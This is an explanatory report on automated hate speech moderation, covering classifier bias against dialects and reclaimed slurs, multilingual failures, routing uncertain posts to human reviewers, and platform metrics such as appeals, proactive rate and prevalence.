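Some people are much more likely than others to have their posts misjudged. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the early evidence. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity because it appears so often in abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive by models. Annotators were less likely to label these tweets offensive after learning the likely dialect. Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. In 2021, Dias Oliva and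 colleagues found that a toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

HateCheck, a set of test sentences from the same year, helps explain these errors. Four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing a reclaimed slur, but nearly all harmless sentences containing swear words. Their training data probably included plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

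More recent tests have found similar problems. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, reports that ToxicBERT gave text in African American English toxicity scores averaging 1.8 times those for standard American English. *Lost in Moderation* tested Perspective and moderation services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon with more than five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. All of them wrongly flagged counter-speech, which often quotes abuse to answer it, and all missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

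Whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech often depends on who is speaking. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that members of their own community have reclaimed. The study used 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. Participants said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech if the author belonged to the community, and whether they would if the author did not.

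For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's identity attack score differed from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported by an average of 0.14 when they assumed the author was not Black, and by 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. None of these posts scored below 0.40, so with a review band from 0.2 to 0.9, Perspective would not have cleared any of them automatically, including a paraphrase of a song lyric. For the b-word, the scores fit slightly better for community members than for outsiders.

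Even people from the same community disagreed. Their agreement on whether to report a post by a community member was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study is small, and its participants came from networks for people who work in AI, but it suggests that asking one Black or gay reviewer will not reliably settle what a post means.

Urbinati and colleagues looked for unequal treatment in the confidence scores by checking whether each model's probabilities fitted individual annotators' labels better or worse than the majority's. They concluded that the models are least certain about labels from non-white annotators. Their figures support that conclusion on one dataset, where the group that differed most from the overall pattern was either non-white men or non-white women for every model. On the other dataset, however, non-white men were the group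 closest to the overall pattern for 10 of the 11 models. The method also makes large groups look closer to the overall pattern, because a group that supplies most of the labels largely determines that pattern.

### Languages with little training data

Sabadin and colleagues also tested five moderation systems in 11 languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as counter-speech and mentions of identity, and hateful sentences without slurs or swear words. The table gives some results for Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model from 2025. "Ranking" is the chance that a hateful sentence scores above a harmless one, and the last column gives native speakers' average accuracy on the two kinds of sentence.

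| Language | Harmless flagged | Hateful missed | Ranking | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| German | 31% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The model could hardly tell hateful Hindi from harmless Hindi, and it flagged little of either. Hindi speakers therefore fared best on wrongful flags, but this doesn't mean they got the best treatment overall.

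A larger model did not solve the problem. Moving from a much smaller version of Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average ranking from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in Hindi. The guard models are not designed for moderating hate speech, and the strongest general-purpose models of 2026 may do better. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes safety software, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing systems fail.

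### One threshold, two groups

A platform can apply the same threshold to everyone and still remove far more innocent posts from one group. Suppose groups A and B each write 10,000 innocent posts, but group B uses a dialect that the classifier tends to score too highly.

| Score | Innocent posts, group A | Innocent posts, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.67 | 700 | 1,300 |
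| 0.67 to 0.9 | 200 | 400 |
| Above 0.9 | 100 | 300 |

If the platform has no reviewers and removes every post that scores above 0.67, it removes 3% of group A's innocent posts and 7% of group B's. Ghimire describes the threshold as the more serious source of harm because it appears neutral but turns biased scores into unequal treatment.

But the scores do not mean the same thing for both groups. Suppose each group also writes 300 hateful posts that score above 0.9. Then 75% of group A's posts in that range are hateful (300 out of 400), compared with 50% of group B's (300 out of 600). Using one threshold for both groups therefore means removing group B's posts on weaker evidence.

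The platform could set a higher threshold for group B, but then it would have to guess the dialect or ethnicity of everyone who posts. It might also miss more hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also gives its speakers less protection from abuse. It would be better to correct the scores by training on more harmless posts in the dialect, labeled by people who understand it, and then to check calibration separately for each group.

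### Does human review help these speakers?

Sending doubtful posts to people could protect group B, because a person who knows the dialect can clear a post that the classifier misread. It could also mean that group B's posts face more delay and scrutiny. In the example, a review band from 0.2 to 0.9 sends 9% of group A's innocent posts to a person and 17% of group B's. The number of wrongful removals then depends on the reviewers:

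| Policy | Wrongly removed, group A | Wrongly removed, group B |
|---|---|---|
| No review, threshold of 0.67 | 300 | 700 |
| Review, no mistakes by reviewers | 100 | 300 |
| Review, reviewers remove 5% of innocent posts | 145 | 385 |
| Review, reviewers remove 5% for A and 30% for B | 145 | 810 |

Review leaves group B better off than having no reviewers if the reviewers wrongly remove fewer than about 24% of its innocent posts, and worse off if they remove more. Even perfect reviewers cannot save the 300 posts that score above 0.9, because they never see them. Both groups lose fewer posts with review, but group B's innocent posts become three times as likely to be removed as group A's, up from 2.3 times.

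There is some experimental evidence for both the protection and the extra scrutiny. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* compared 3,017 English posts with versions of the same posts in mixed Tamil and English. A small multilingual model, trained on the English posts, decided whether to allow, flag or review each one. The researchers set its thresholds using English posts and kept them fixed.

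| Posts and method | Innocent posts flagged | Hateful posts allowed | All posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, two thresholds | 6.9% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Mixed, two thresholds | 10.4% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| English, confidence rule | 3.1% | 4.1% | 19.7% |
| Mixed, confidence rule | 3.2% | 1.6% | 41.7% |

With two thresholds, people who mixed languages had more innocent posts flagged and more than twice as many posts reviewed. The model flagged a mixed-language version of the statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group, but allowed the English version. Of the innocent posts it allowed in English, it sent 34% to review in the mixed-language version.

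The confidence rule, which sent any post with a confidence below 0.965 to review, almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags. But it did so by sending 42% of the mixed posts to review, compared with 20% of the English ones, so people writing mixed posts would more often have to wait for a person's decision. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it does not show whether those decisions would have been right. A language model wrote the mixed posts, and real ones may be harder or easier to classify.

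The harm from extra review depends on whether a post stays visible while it waits. If it does, an innocent author may never notice the review, but if the platform hides the post, a reply to the news could appear only after people have stopped discussing it. A platform that hides posts during review should therefore count the delay as part of C_h. These delays will mainly affect people who use dialects or mix languages.

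When the researchers translated the posts entirely into Tamil, the confidence rule flagged only 0.7% of the innocent ones, but it sent 79% of all posts to human reviewers. The rule would protect Tamil speakers from most automatic mistakes only if the platform could find enough people who read Tamil to review that many posts.

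## Sending uncertain posts to human reviewers

Reviewers are in short supply in every language, not only Tamil. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that Facebook's teams reviewed more than two million items a day, in a note that the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) later released among its emails. By 2020, users and software were reporting more than three million items a day, according to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020). Facebook then had 15,000 moderators, Google about 10,000 and Twitter about 1,500, while users of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter made billions of posts and uploads a day. Complaints also take up some of these reviewers' time, because EU law gives users a right to human review.

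Some platforms still rely on people for nearly all hate speech decisions. *HateBuffer* cites X's transparency report for 2024, in which software alone handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech.

### Which posts people should see first

A platform can send reviewers the posts with the highest hatefulness scores, or the posts whose scores are closest to 0.5. Suppose software removes everything that scores above 0.5 and leaves the rest up, with these invented results:

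| Score | Posts | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 100 wrongful removals |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1,000 | 400 wrongful removals |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,000 | 300 misses |
| Below 0.1 | 97,000 | 500 misses |

Reviewers with time for 1,000 posts would see 100 mistakes if they checked the posts with the highest scores, and about 350 if they checked the least certain posts, half from each of the middle groups. With time for 2,000 posts, they would see 500 mistakes among the highest scores and 700 among the least certain posts.

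But those 500 mistakes are all of the wrongful removals. Reviewing the least certain posts leaves 100 innocent posts down, because the classifier was confident they were hateful. A platform that cares mainly about wrongful removals could reasonably choose the queue that contains fewer mistakes overall. Neither queue includes the 500 hateful posts that scored below 0.1.

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) is the founding study of how to choose which posts to send to human reviewers. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, from Jigsaw and Google Research, trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They tested the classifiers on other Wikipedia comments, about 10% of them toxic, and on a million comments from news sites, about 2.5% of them toxic. They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty: an ordinary BERT classifier's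 own score, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, SNGP and an ensemble of SNGP models. A simulated moderator, who was always right, reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

The news comments were much harder to classify. The chance that the ordinary classifier scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one fell from 97% to 78%. Its accuracy still rose from 92% to 96%, because toxic comments were rarer. Approving every news comment would have been about 97.5% accurate.

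The better queue depended on the measure and on how much people could review:

| Measure | Little review | More review |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of comments after corrections | Least certain | Least certain |
| Accuracy, Wikipedia | Least certain | Highest scores, above about 10% |
| Accuracy, news sites | Least certain | Highest scores, above about 5% |

The news row shows which queue the best system used with classifiers trained in the standard way. On Wikipedia comments, changing the queue improved the ranking more than switching between any of the five methods. Kivlichan and colleagues conclude that sending the least certain comments "consistently outperforms" sending the most toxic ones, but this is true only of the ranking measure. A platform that uses one threshold will probably care more about the number of mistakes at that threshold, and by that measure the better queue depends on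 reviewers' capacity.

The change happens because the classifiers wrongly flagged harmless comments more readily than they missed toxic ones. Reviewers who start from the highest scores first see comments that are in fact toxic, so they have little to correct. They then reach the wrongly flagged comments. The news sites had fewer toxic comments to get through, so the change came sooner.

The largest platforms can review far less than 5% of what users post, which is a reason to send reviewers the posts the classifier is least certain about. But if a platform lets only people remove posts, reviewers also have to see the posts that are likely to be removed. For that case, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest a queue that mixes the two.

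Their formula for uncertainty, p × (1 − p), is highest at 0.5 and so gives the two errors equal weight. With the earlier costs of 10 for a wrongful removal and 5 for a miss, the most valuable post to review has a p of 0.67, where either automatic decision has an expected cost of 3.33. At 0.5, the better decision has an expected cost of 2.50. If the platform can't review the whole band from 0.2 to 0.9, it should trim both ends, perhaps to 0.5 and 0.75, the limits it would choose if a review cost 2.5 instead of 1.

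Yadav warns that choosing posts by the model's confidence can systematically hide satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language from reviewers. Some places in the queue should therefore go to posts chosen in other ways.

### What a review adds

Kivlichan and colleagues also give a simple formula for the benefit of review:

system accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed posts the model had wrong

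Suppose a classifier is right about 92% of posts, people review 10% of them, and the classifier was wrong about 30% of the ones they review. Then

0.92 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.95

Out of 1,000 posts, the classifier gets 920 right. Reviewers read 100 of the posts and correct 30, which brings the number of right decisions to 950. We can add the 30 corrections to the 920 because a perfect reviewer changes only wrong decisions.

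Now suppose reviewers are wrong 10% of the time. They correct 27 of the 30 mistakes, but they also overturn 7 of the 70 right decisions. The total is 940. In general, the reviewers' error rate on those posts has to be subtracted from the classifier's:

0.92 + 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.94

The table compares this queue with one filled at random, in which the classifier is wrong about only 8% of posts.

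| Reviewers' error rate | Accuracy, uncertain posts reviewed | Accuracy, random posts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| 10% | 0.940 | 0.918 |
| 20% | 0.930 | 0.908 |
| 30% | 0.920 | 0.898 |

Human review raises accuracy only if reviewers make fewer mistakes than the classifier on the same posts. Reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time lower accuracy when posts are sent to them at random, because the classifier is wrong less often than that on such posts. A reviewer's average error rate also understates how often they will be wrong on uncertain posts, because the posts that confuse a classifier often confuse people.

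Having three people vote on each post would cut a 10% error rate to 2.8%, if their mistakes were independent. But the same staff could review only a third as many posts. If the classifier was wrong about 30% of the posts they no longer reviewed, overall accuracy would be about 0.929, lower than the 0.94 from single reviews. Three votes make sense when most of the classifier's mistakes are near the front of the queue, or when a wrong decision would be unusually harmful.

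### When to stop reviewing

Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, propose a way to decide how many posts people should review:

1. Take labelled posts that the classifier did not see in training, and sort them from least to most certain.
2. Calculate the accuracy of the whole system if people correctly decided the first 1%, the first 2% and so on. The resulting curve rises steeply and then flattens.
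3. Draw a straight line for the accuracy that the same amount of review would achieve if people chose posts at random.
4. Stop where the curve is furthest above the line.

Beyond what is called the saturation point, the classifier is less likely to have mislabeled the next post in the queue than a post picked at random from the whole set.

One of their three datasets contained 40,000 Wikipedia comments. They call it a hate speech dataset, although its labels are for toxicity. The table gives the results with Monte Carlo dropout for a small convolutional network (CNN) and for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Their version of F1 equals accuracy when each comment has one label, so we can use the formula above to calculate how the results would change if reviewers were wrong 10% of the time.

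| Classifier | F1 without review | Comments reviewed | F1, perfect reviewers | F1, reviewers wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 90.6 | 31.6% | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| DistilBERT | 94.1 | 23.9% | 99.4 | 97.0 |

Reviewer error would take away more than 40% of the improvement in both cases. The review is still worthwhile, because the classifiers were wrong about more than a fifth of the comments in the queue. The classifiers' ordinary scores did almost as well as Monte Carlo dropout, so a platform may not need the extra computation that dropout requires. With ordinary scores, the CNN reached 98.08 after people reviewed 31.7% of comments.

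Reviewers who make mistakes should stop before the saturation point. DistilBERT misclassified roughly 6% of all comments, so by the saturation point it misclassifies only around 6% of the next comments in the queue. Reviewers with a 10% error rate would add more mistakes there than they removed. They should stop when the classifier's error rate on the next comments falls to 10%.

The method also doesn't account for the number of reviewers. On a platform with a million posts a day, 23.9% is 239,000 posts. If each reviewer handles 700 in a shift, the platform needs about 340 reviewers every day. Andersen and Maalej acknowledge that even a small share can mean an enormous amount of work. They also note that the saturation point may no longer be right if live posts differ from the test data, for example during a major news event.

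### Why reviewers get posts wrong

An error rate of 10% is realistic for human reviewers, and may be low for hate speech. In the note released by the Dutch Ministry of Health, Zuckerberg said that Facebook's review teams made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. He gave no separate figure for hate speech, but his examples of difficult judgements included distinguishing people who condemn a slur from people who use it to attack others. Barrett points out that at three million reviews a day, a 10% error rate means 300,000 mistakes a day.

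Time pressure is one likely cause. Christopher Gray, who moderated Facebook posts for a contractor in Dublin from 2017, told Barrett that moderators were supposed to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each item. That came to 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift, and Gray sometimes handled 1,000 when the queue was long. Facebook says its contractors do not enforce quotas and that reviewers may take as long as they need. Facebook also calls the moderators' training "extensive", but Gray describes it as eight days of cursory slide presentations.

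Automating the clear cases will slow reviewers down, because only the difficult posts are left. A reviewer who has to open a thread and find out who wrote a joke about a Polish wedding may need two minutes. At that rate, an eight-hour shift covers at most 240 posts. A platform that plans its staffing around the old pace will either build a backlog or push its reviewers to guess.

More time doesn't help if the reviewer can't see the conversation or read the language. Facebook's moderators collectively understood more than 50 languages in 2020, when the platform supported more than 100, and they used translation software for the rest. A translation can easily lose the difference between a word used as a slur and the same word used in a friendly way within a community.

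Reviewers may also go along with the software's suggestion, as Dietrich fears. Suppose they see its verdict on each of the 100 posts in the earlier example, and they accept all 70 correct verdicts and half of the 30 wrong ones. They correct 15 mistakes, so accuracy is 0.935. They also agree with the software 85% of the time, which a manager could easily misread as proof that the software is reliable.

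There is little direct evidence of this problem in hate speech moderation. *Power Echoes* (2026), a paper on disputes between users of unequal status, cites research in which new forms of bias emerged when people moderated with AI. It also notes that moderators working without AI can focus too much on some kinds of abuse and become less sensitive to others. A platform can test its own reviewers by hiding the classifier's verdict on a random share of posts and comparing those decisions with the ones reviewers make when they see the verdict.

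Software can help reviewers without telling them what to decide. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes using a language model to point out the parts of the policy that apply to a post. *BiasX* (2023) gave people acting as moderators an explanation of the social bias implied by a post. They could also choose a middle option, "moderate", for prejudiced posts that did not call for violence or hate. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), moderators instead decide in advance when to trust the model. They might trust it on posts containing a particular threat, but not on posts containing a slur that some people have reclaimed.

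### A second AI model as the reviewer

A platform could also send uncertain posts to a stronger AI model. Meta compared AI with human reviewers in 2026. The formula for human reviewers also applies to a second model. DistilBERT was wrong about 22% of the comments in its queue, so a second model would improve accuracy only if it was wrong about fewer than 22% of those comments, regardless of its error rate on ordinary comments.

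The second model also needs to make different mistakes from the first. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged most of the benign ToxiGen statements. If one of them reviewed the other's removals, it would probably confirm many of the wrongful ones.

AI can also check human decisions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* suggests that a model could check a moderator's written reasons for vague criticism or a misunderstanding of the post. This would be useful where reviewers have to explain a removal to the post's author, but not where they only click a button.

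Users may not accept even an accurate AI reviewer. *Lost in Moderation* cites research by Ozanne and colleagues showing that people are more likely to question an AI moderator's fairness when the content is unclear. Unclear posts are the ones a platform would send to the second model.

### Harm to reviewers

Gray and another former Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, told Barrett that they suffered from insomnia, nightmares and anxiety, and that doctors had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. Gray sued Facebook and the contractor in 2019, and Facebook denied liability. In a separate case in California, Facebook agreed in May 2020 to a $52 million settlement covering more than 10,000 current and former moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. Each could receive $1,000 for medical screening, and those with evidence of serious harm up to $50,000.

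The worst material Gray and Burke described was video of killings, torture and child abuse. Their accounts do not show how much harm comes from reading hateful text, and Barrett calls for more research on the risks of moderation. But hate speech can be especially hard on reviewers who belong to the group it attacks, and a platform that wants reviewers who understand a community's language will often hire from that community.

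Automatic removal can spare reviewers some of the most blatant hate speech, but a queue of uncertain posts still contains plenty of it, and reviewers have to think about each post for longer. Rewriting the text to make it less upsetting, as HateBuffer does, could hide the word or tone that decides the case, so reviewers need a way to see the original. Barrett recommends that platforms employ moderators directly, double their number and provide on-site medical care. These measures would make each review more expensive, but they could reduce both the harm to reviewers and their mistakes.

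### While a post waits

The platform has to do something with a post until a reviewer reaches it. It can:

- leave the post up
- hold it back until someone has reviewed it
- show it to fewer people
- put a warning in front of it
- ask the author to reconsider before it appears

If the only options during the wait are to hold a post or leave it up, the earlier harm values can guide the choice. When both kinds of harm build up at the same rate during the wait, the threshold is the same as without reviewers. With values of 10 and 5, posts in the review band that score below 0.67 should stay up while they wait, and posts between 0.67 and 0.9 should be held. But the harm may not build up evenly. A threat can do most of its damage in the first hour, and so can holding back a comment on breaking news.

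The wait for human review may be long. According to the European Commission's *First results published under revised code conduct countering illegal hate speech online*, platforms that signed the code have promised to review at least half of the reports from designated expert organisations within 24 hours. A platform can keep that promise and still leave nearly half of those reports unreviewed for more than a day.

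A small shortage of reviewers also creates a growing backlog. If 10,000 posts arrive each day and reviewers can handle 9,000, the backlog reaches 10,000 posts after ten days. Holding a post in that queue can affect its author much as removing it would. A platform should therefore narrow the review band when the queue grows, and release held posts after a fixed time unless there is a strong reason not to.

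### Quarantine, warnings and prompts

Ullmann and Tomalin (2019), in *Quarantining online hate speech*, propose treating suspected hate speech like a suspicious email. They object that platforms usually act only after someone has read a post and complained, when the harm is already done. Under their proposal:

1. A classifier checks each post before it appears.
2. If the post looks like hate speech, the system holds it and alerts the person it is addressed to.
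3. The alert gives the sender's name, the suspected type of hate speech and a severity score.
4. The recipient decides whether to read the post and whether it should appear.

Their example is the skier Gus Kenworthy, whose YouTube channel attracted homophobic abuse after he came out as gay. Kenworthy would have seen a warning that a comment might be homophobic, and could have chosen not to read it.

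They describe three versions. In one, only the sender and recipient get an alert, and everyone else can see the post if both agree. In another, every reader gets a warning and has to choose to see the post. In the third, each user chooses which kinds of hate speech to be warned about.

Quarantine should make a classifier's mistakes less harmful. In the earlier example of a million posts, recipients could release all 9,950 wrongly flagged posts without waiting for a paid reviewer. CRASSH, the Cambridge research centre where Ullmann works, claims in *Tackling the problem of online hate speech* that quarantine removes the need for companies or governments to decide which messages are acceptable. That goes too far, because somebody still has to define hate speech for the classifier and set the threshold for quarantine.

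Letting the recipient decide for everyone can also harm free expression. A politician could refuse to release criticism that the classifier had wrongly flagged, and no other user would ever see it. Some recipients may also welcome hate speech. Ullmann and Tomalin discuss a neo-Nazi who posts antisemitic material on another neo-Nazi's page. Both would agree to publish it, so only warnings could protect other readers. Letting each reader choose handles both cases better, though it does nothing about the effect of hate speech on people who want to read it.

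A more basic flaw is that the severity score comes from the classifier's confidence, which doesn't measure severity. A classifier can be very confident that a mild insult is hateful and unsure about a coded threat. The alert could make an innocent author look like an extremist, or make a real threat seem minor. It would be safer to say only that the post might contain hate speech.

Ullmann and Tomalin also suggest, but do not test, that alerts could deter senders because dealing with one every time is tiresome. A prompt asking the author to reconsider does little harm when the classifier is wrong, since the author can dismiss it and post anyway. It might stop someone who is angry, though not someone determined to spread hatred. But people whose dialect often triggers the prompt may give up on posts that break no rule. A platform should count how often authors abandon posts after a prompt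 and, if the authors agree, have people check a sample of those posts.

### Showing a post to fewer people

In 2021 Meta's vice president for integrity, Rosen, explained in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company had a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would mistakenly remove more posts by people who describe or condemn hate speech. If a post might be hate speech but the software was not confident enough to remove it, the software might show it to fewer people. It could also stop recommending groups, pages or people that regularly posted such material.

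Facebook has also reduced the reach of posts that break no rule. In the 2018 note, Zuckerberg said that as posts get closer to what is forbidden, people engage with them more, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. He applied this to offensive posts that fall outside the definition of hate speech, and proposed showing borderline posts to fewer people so that users had less reason to write them. A platform that does this has in effect added a second rule with a milder penalty.

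Reducing a post's reach also restricts speech, and it can be harder to challenge than removal. Authors can usually tell when a post has been removed and complain, but if a post reaches a tenth of their usual audience, they may assume that nobody was interested. Rosen does not mention telling authors that their posts have been demoted. He calls prevalence, the share of content views that fall on hate speech, the most important measure. Demoting hateful posts lowers prevalence, but wrongful demotions would not show up in it.

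The case for demotion is that it is milder than removal, as Dietrich argues, and easier to reverse. The post stays up, friends can still find and answer it, and the platform can restore its reach after a review.

In the cost model, whether demotion is the best choice depends on how much less harm it does than removal. In the earlier example, a post has a 0.6 probability of being hateful, and the expected cost is 3 for leaving it up and 4 for removing it. If halving the post's audience does half the harm of leaving it up plus half the harm of removing it, the expected cost is 3.5, which is worse than leaving it up. Demotion is the best choice only if losing half the audience does much less than half the harm of removal. If it does a quarter of that harm, the expected cost falls to 2.5 (half of 3 plus a quarter of 4).

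Some evidence suggests that users don't see wrongful demotion as trivial. In the survey by Lammerts and colleagues, participants judged it about 3.5 times as bad to rank an innocent post lower as to leave a post visible while a moderator checked it.

Reviewers also have to reverse mistaken demotions in time, which they can't do if the posts never reach them. Demotion is much easier to defend when the platform tells the author, sends the post to a reviewer and lifts the demotion if no one has reviewed the post within, say, a day.

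## Measuring wrongful removals and missed hate speech on real platforms

Wrongful removals and missed hate speech are both hard to count, and some of the figures companies publish can make either one look much smaller than it is. Users often notice when their posts disappear, and some appeal, so companies cite successful appeals as a measure of wrongful removals. Nobody is notified when a classifier misses hate speech.

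### Appeals and YouTube's removals in 2020

When the pandemic sent reviewers home in 2020, YouTube could either remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check or let software remove videos that no person had seen. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the second option, knowing that some permitted videos would be removed. The counts below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

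| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Users appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. This is good evidence that the software made more mistakes without reviewers.

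We can't tell from appeals data how many removals were wrong. The true rate of wrongful removal in the second quarter was 1.4% only if every removal that nobody appealed was correct. If those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the rate was about 50%, or more than 5 million videos. The true rate is probably much closer to 1.4%, because people who upload spam have little reason to appeal.

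YouTube also reduced the incentive to appeal. It normally gives a channel a strike (a formal penalty) when it removes a video for breaking the rules, but in 2020 it stopped doing so for most videos that software removed without human review. Uploaders with no strike to overturn had less to gain from an appeal, so wrongful removals may have risen by more than the reinstatements suggest.

YouTube's account gives some idea of how many wrongful removals its reviewers had been preventing. Each quarter, they clear millions of videos that software has flagged. Those videos don't appear in the appeals data because YouTube never removed them.

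The episode is weak evidence about hate speech in particular. Child safety, spam and nudity accounted for about three-quarters of the removals, based on figures in Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), although The Stanford Daily's *‘People will always disagree’* (2021) describes the episode as a case of AI hate speech detection. YouTube also removed 2 billion comments that quarter. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains that the appeals total counts only appeals against video removals, so it doesn't measure mistaken comment removals.

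An outside body can review a platform's moderation decisions, but it sees only the cases that people bring. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. Some platforms had removed too much and others too little. To estimate an error rate for all removals, a platform still has to check a random sample of them.

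### Deleted comments in France, Germany and Sweden

Outsiders can't usually see what a platform has removed, but they can record posts and watch which ones disappear. The think tank behind The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) did this for comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to media outlets and politicians. It followed ten of each in France, Germany and Sweden for two weeks in the summer of 2023:

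1. Software collected the comments on recent posts every ten minutes on Facebook and every eight minutes on YouTube.
2. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4%) later disappeared.
3. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,000 deleted comments for each platform in France and Germany. In Sweden, they used all 813 from Facebook and all 811 from YouTube.
4. Legal experts judged whether each comment broke national criminal law on speech.
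5. Native speakers sorted the legal comments into hate speech, other derogatory speech, spam, incomprehensible comments and general expressions of opinion.

In the table, the last three columns are shares of the deleted comments.

| Comments | Deleted | Legal | General opinion | Legal hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, France | 1.2% | 92.1% | about 57% | 1.1% |
| Facebook, Germany | 0.6% | 99.7% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
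| Facebook, Sweden | 0.5% | 94.6% | about 57% | 1.3% |
| YouTube, France | 7.2% | 87.5% | about 67% | 3.0% |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.5% | 98.9% | 80.7% | 3.8% |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.1% | 94.6% | about 67% | 18.7% |

A legal comment can still break a platform's rules, which explains some of the deletions. Nearly a fifth of the deleted comments on Swedish YouTube channels were legal hate speech, and 29.5% of those on Swedish Facebook pages were spam. But more than half of the deleted comments in every sample were general opinions that attacked nobody, such as one denying that there is a climate crisis.

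It is much harder to tell who deleted the content. The researchers couldn't distinguish between deletions by the author, the page owner and the platform. One of their examples of general opinion is a woman's complaint about giving birth without proper pain relief, which she may have taken down herself. They note that Meta itself found 88.8% to 94.8% of the content it acted on in mid-2023, but that doesn't help identify who deleted the content because the figure excludes everything that authors and page owners deleted.

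The method could also miss comments that a filter deleted within a few minutes, before the software recorded them. Automatic removals are likely to be quick, so the samples may contain too few of them.

The Future of Free Speech suggests that Germany's Network Enforcement Act may have led platforms to remove too much content. The high deletion rate on German YouTube channels fits this, but the law also applied to Facebook, where German pages lost a smaller share of comments than French ones.

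The report concludes that removing legal content "may be a bigger problem" than leaving illegal content up, but nobody coded the comments that stayed up as legal or illegal. On the German YouTube channels, about 250 of the 23,070 deleted comments would have been illegal. If just 0.5% of the 178,279 remaining comments were also illegal, about 890 illegal comments would have stayed up, and the deletions would have caught only about a fifth of the total. Deleted legal comments would still far outnumber the illegal ones left up, but we don't know how many of those deletions the platform made.

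### Facebook's 97% and the leaked 5%

The proactive rate is the share of removed content that a company found before any user reported it. Rosen reported in 2021 that Facebook's rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to more than 97%.

The proactive rate, the share of removed posts that software found before users reported them, can be high even when a platform misses nearly all hate speech. Suppose users post 5,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 250 of them. Software found 243 of those, and users reported the other seven. The proactive rate is 97%, but recall is 5%. If the platform hid its report button and users stopped reporting, the proactive rate would rise to 100% even though the platform would be removing fewer hateful posts. Wrongful removals also raise the rate if software makes them before anyone reports the posts.

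Recall of 5% is close to what leaked documents indicated about Facebook. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) cites 2021 disclosures by Frances Haugen, a former employee, that the company removed roughly 5% of hate speech.

Replying to the leak, Rosen accepted that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" but objected to judging Facebook by removals alone. The company also showed some probable hate speech to fewer people. Rosen said only about 0.05% of content views were of hate speech, but did not offer a different estimate of the share of hate speech removed.

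Both figures could be right. Suppose the platform in the example leaves up 4,750 hateful posts, or 95% of them, but shows each to a tenth as many people as an ordinary post. Together they get as many views as 475 ordinary posts, which is about 0.05% of all views. Without the demotion, prevalence would be nearly 0.5%.

Prevalence is the better measure of how much hate speech people see across the platform. It is less useful for measuring the abuse one person receives in replies, because a hateful reply adds almost nothing to the platform-wide average even if its target reads it. Prevalence also doesn't measure wrongful removals.

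### Finding 200 hateful posts

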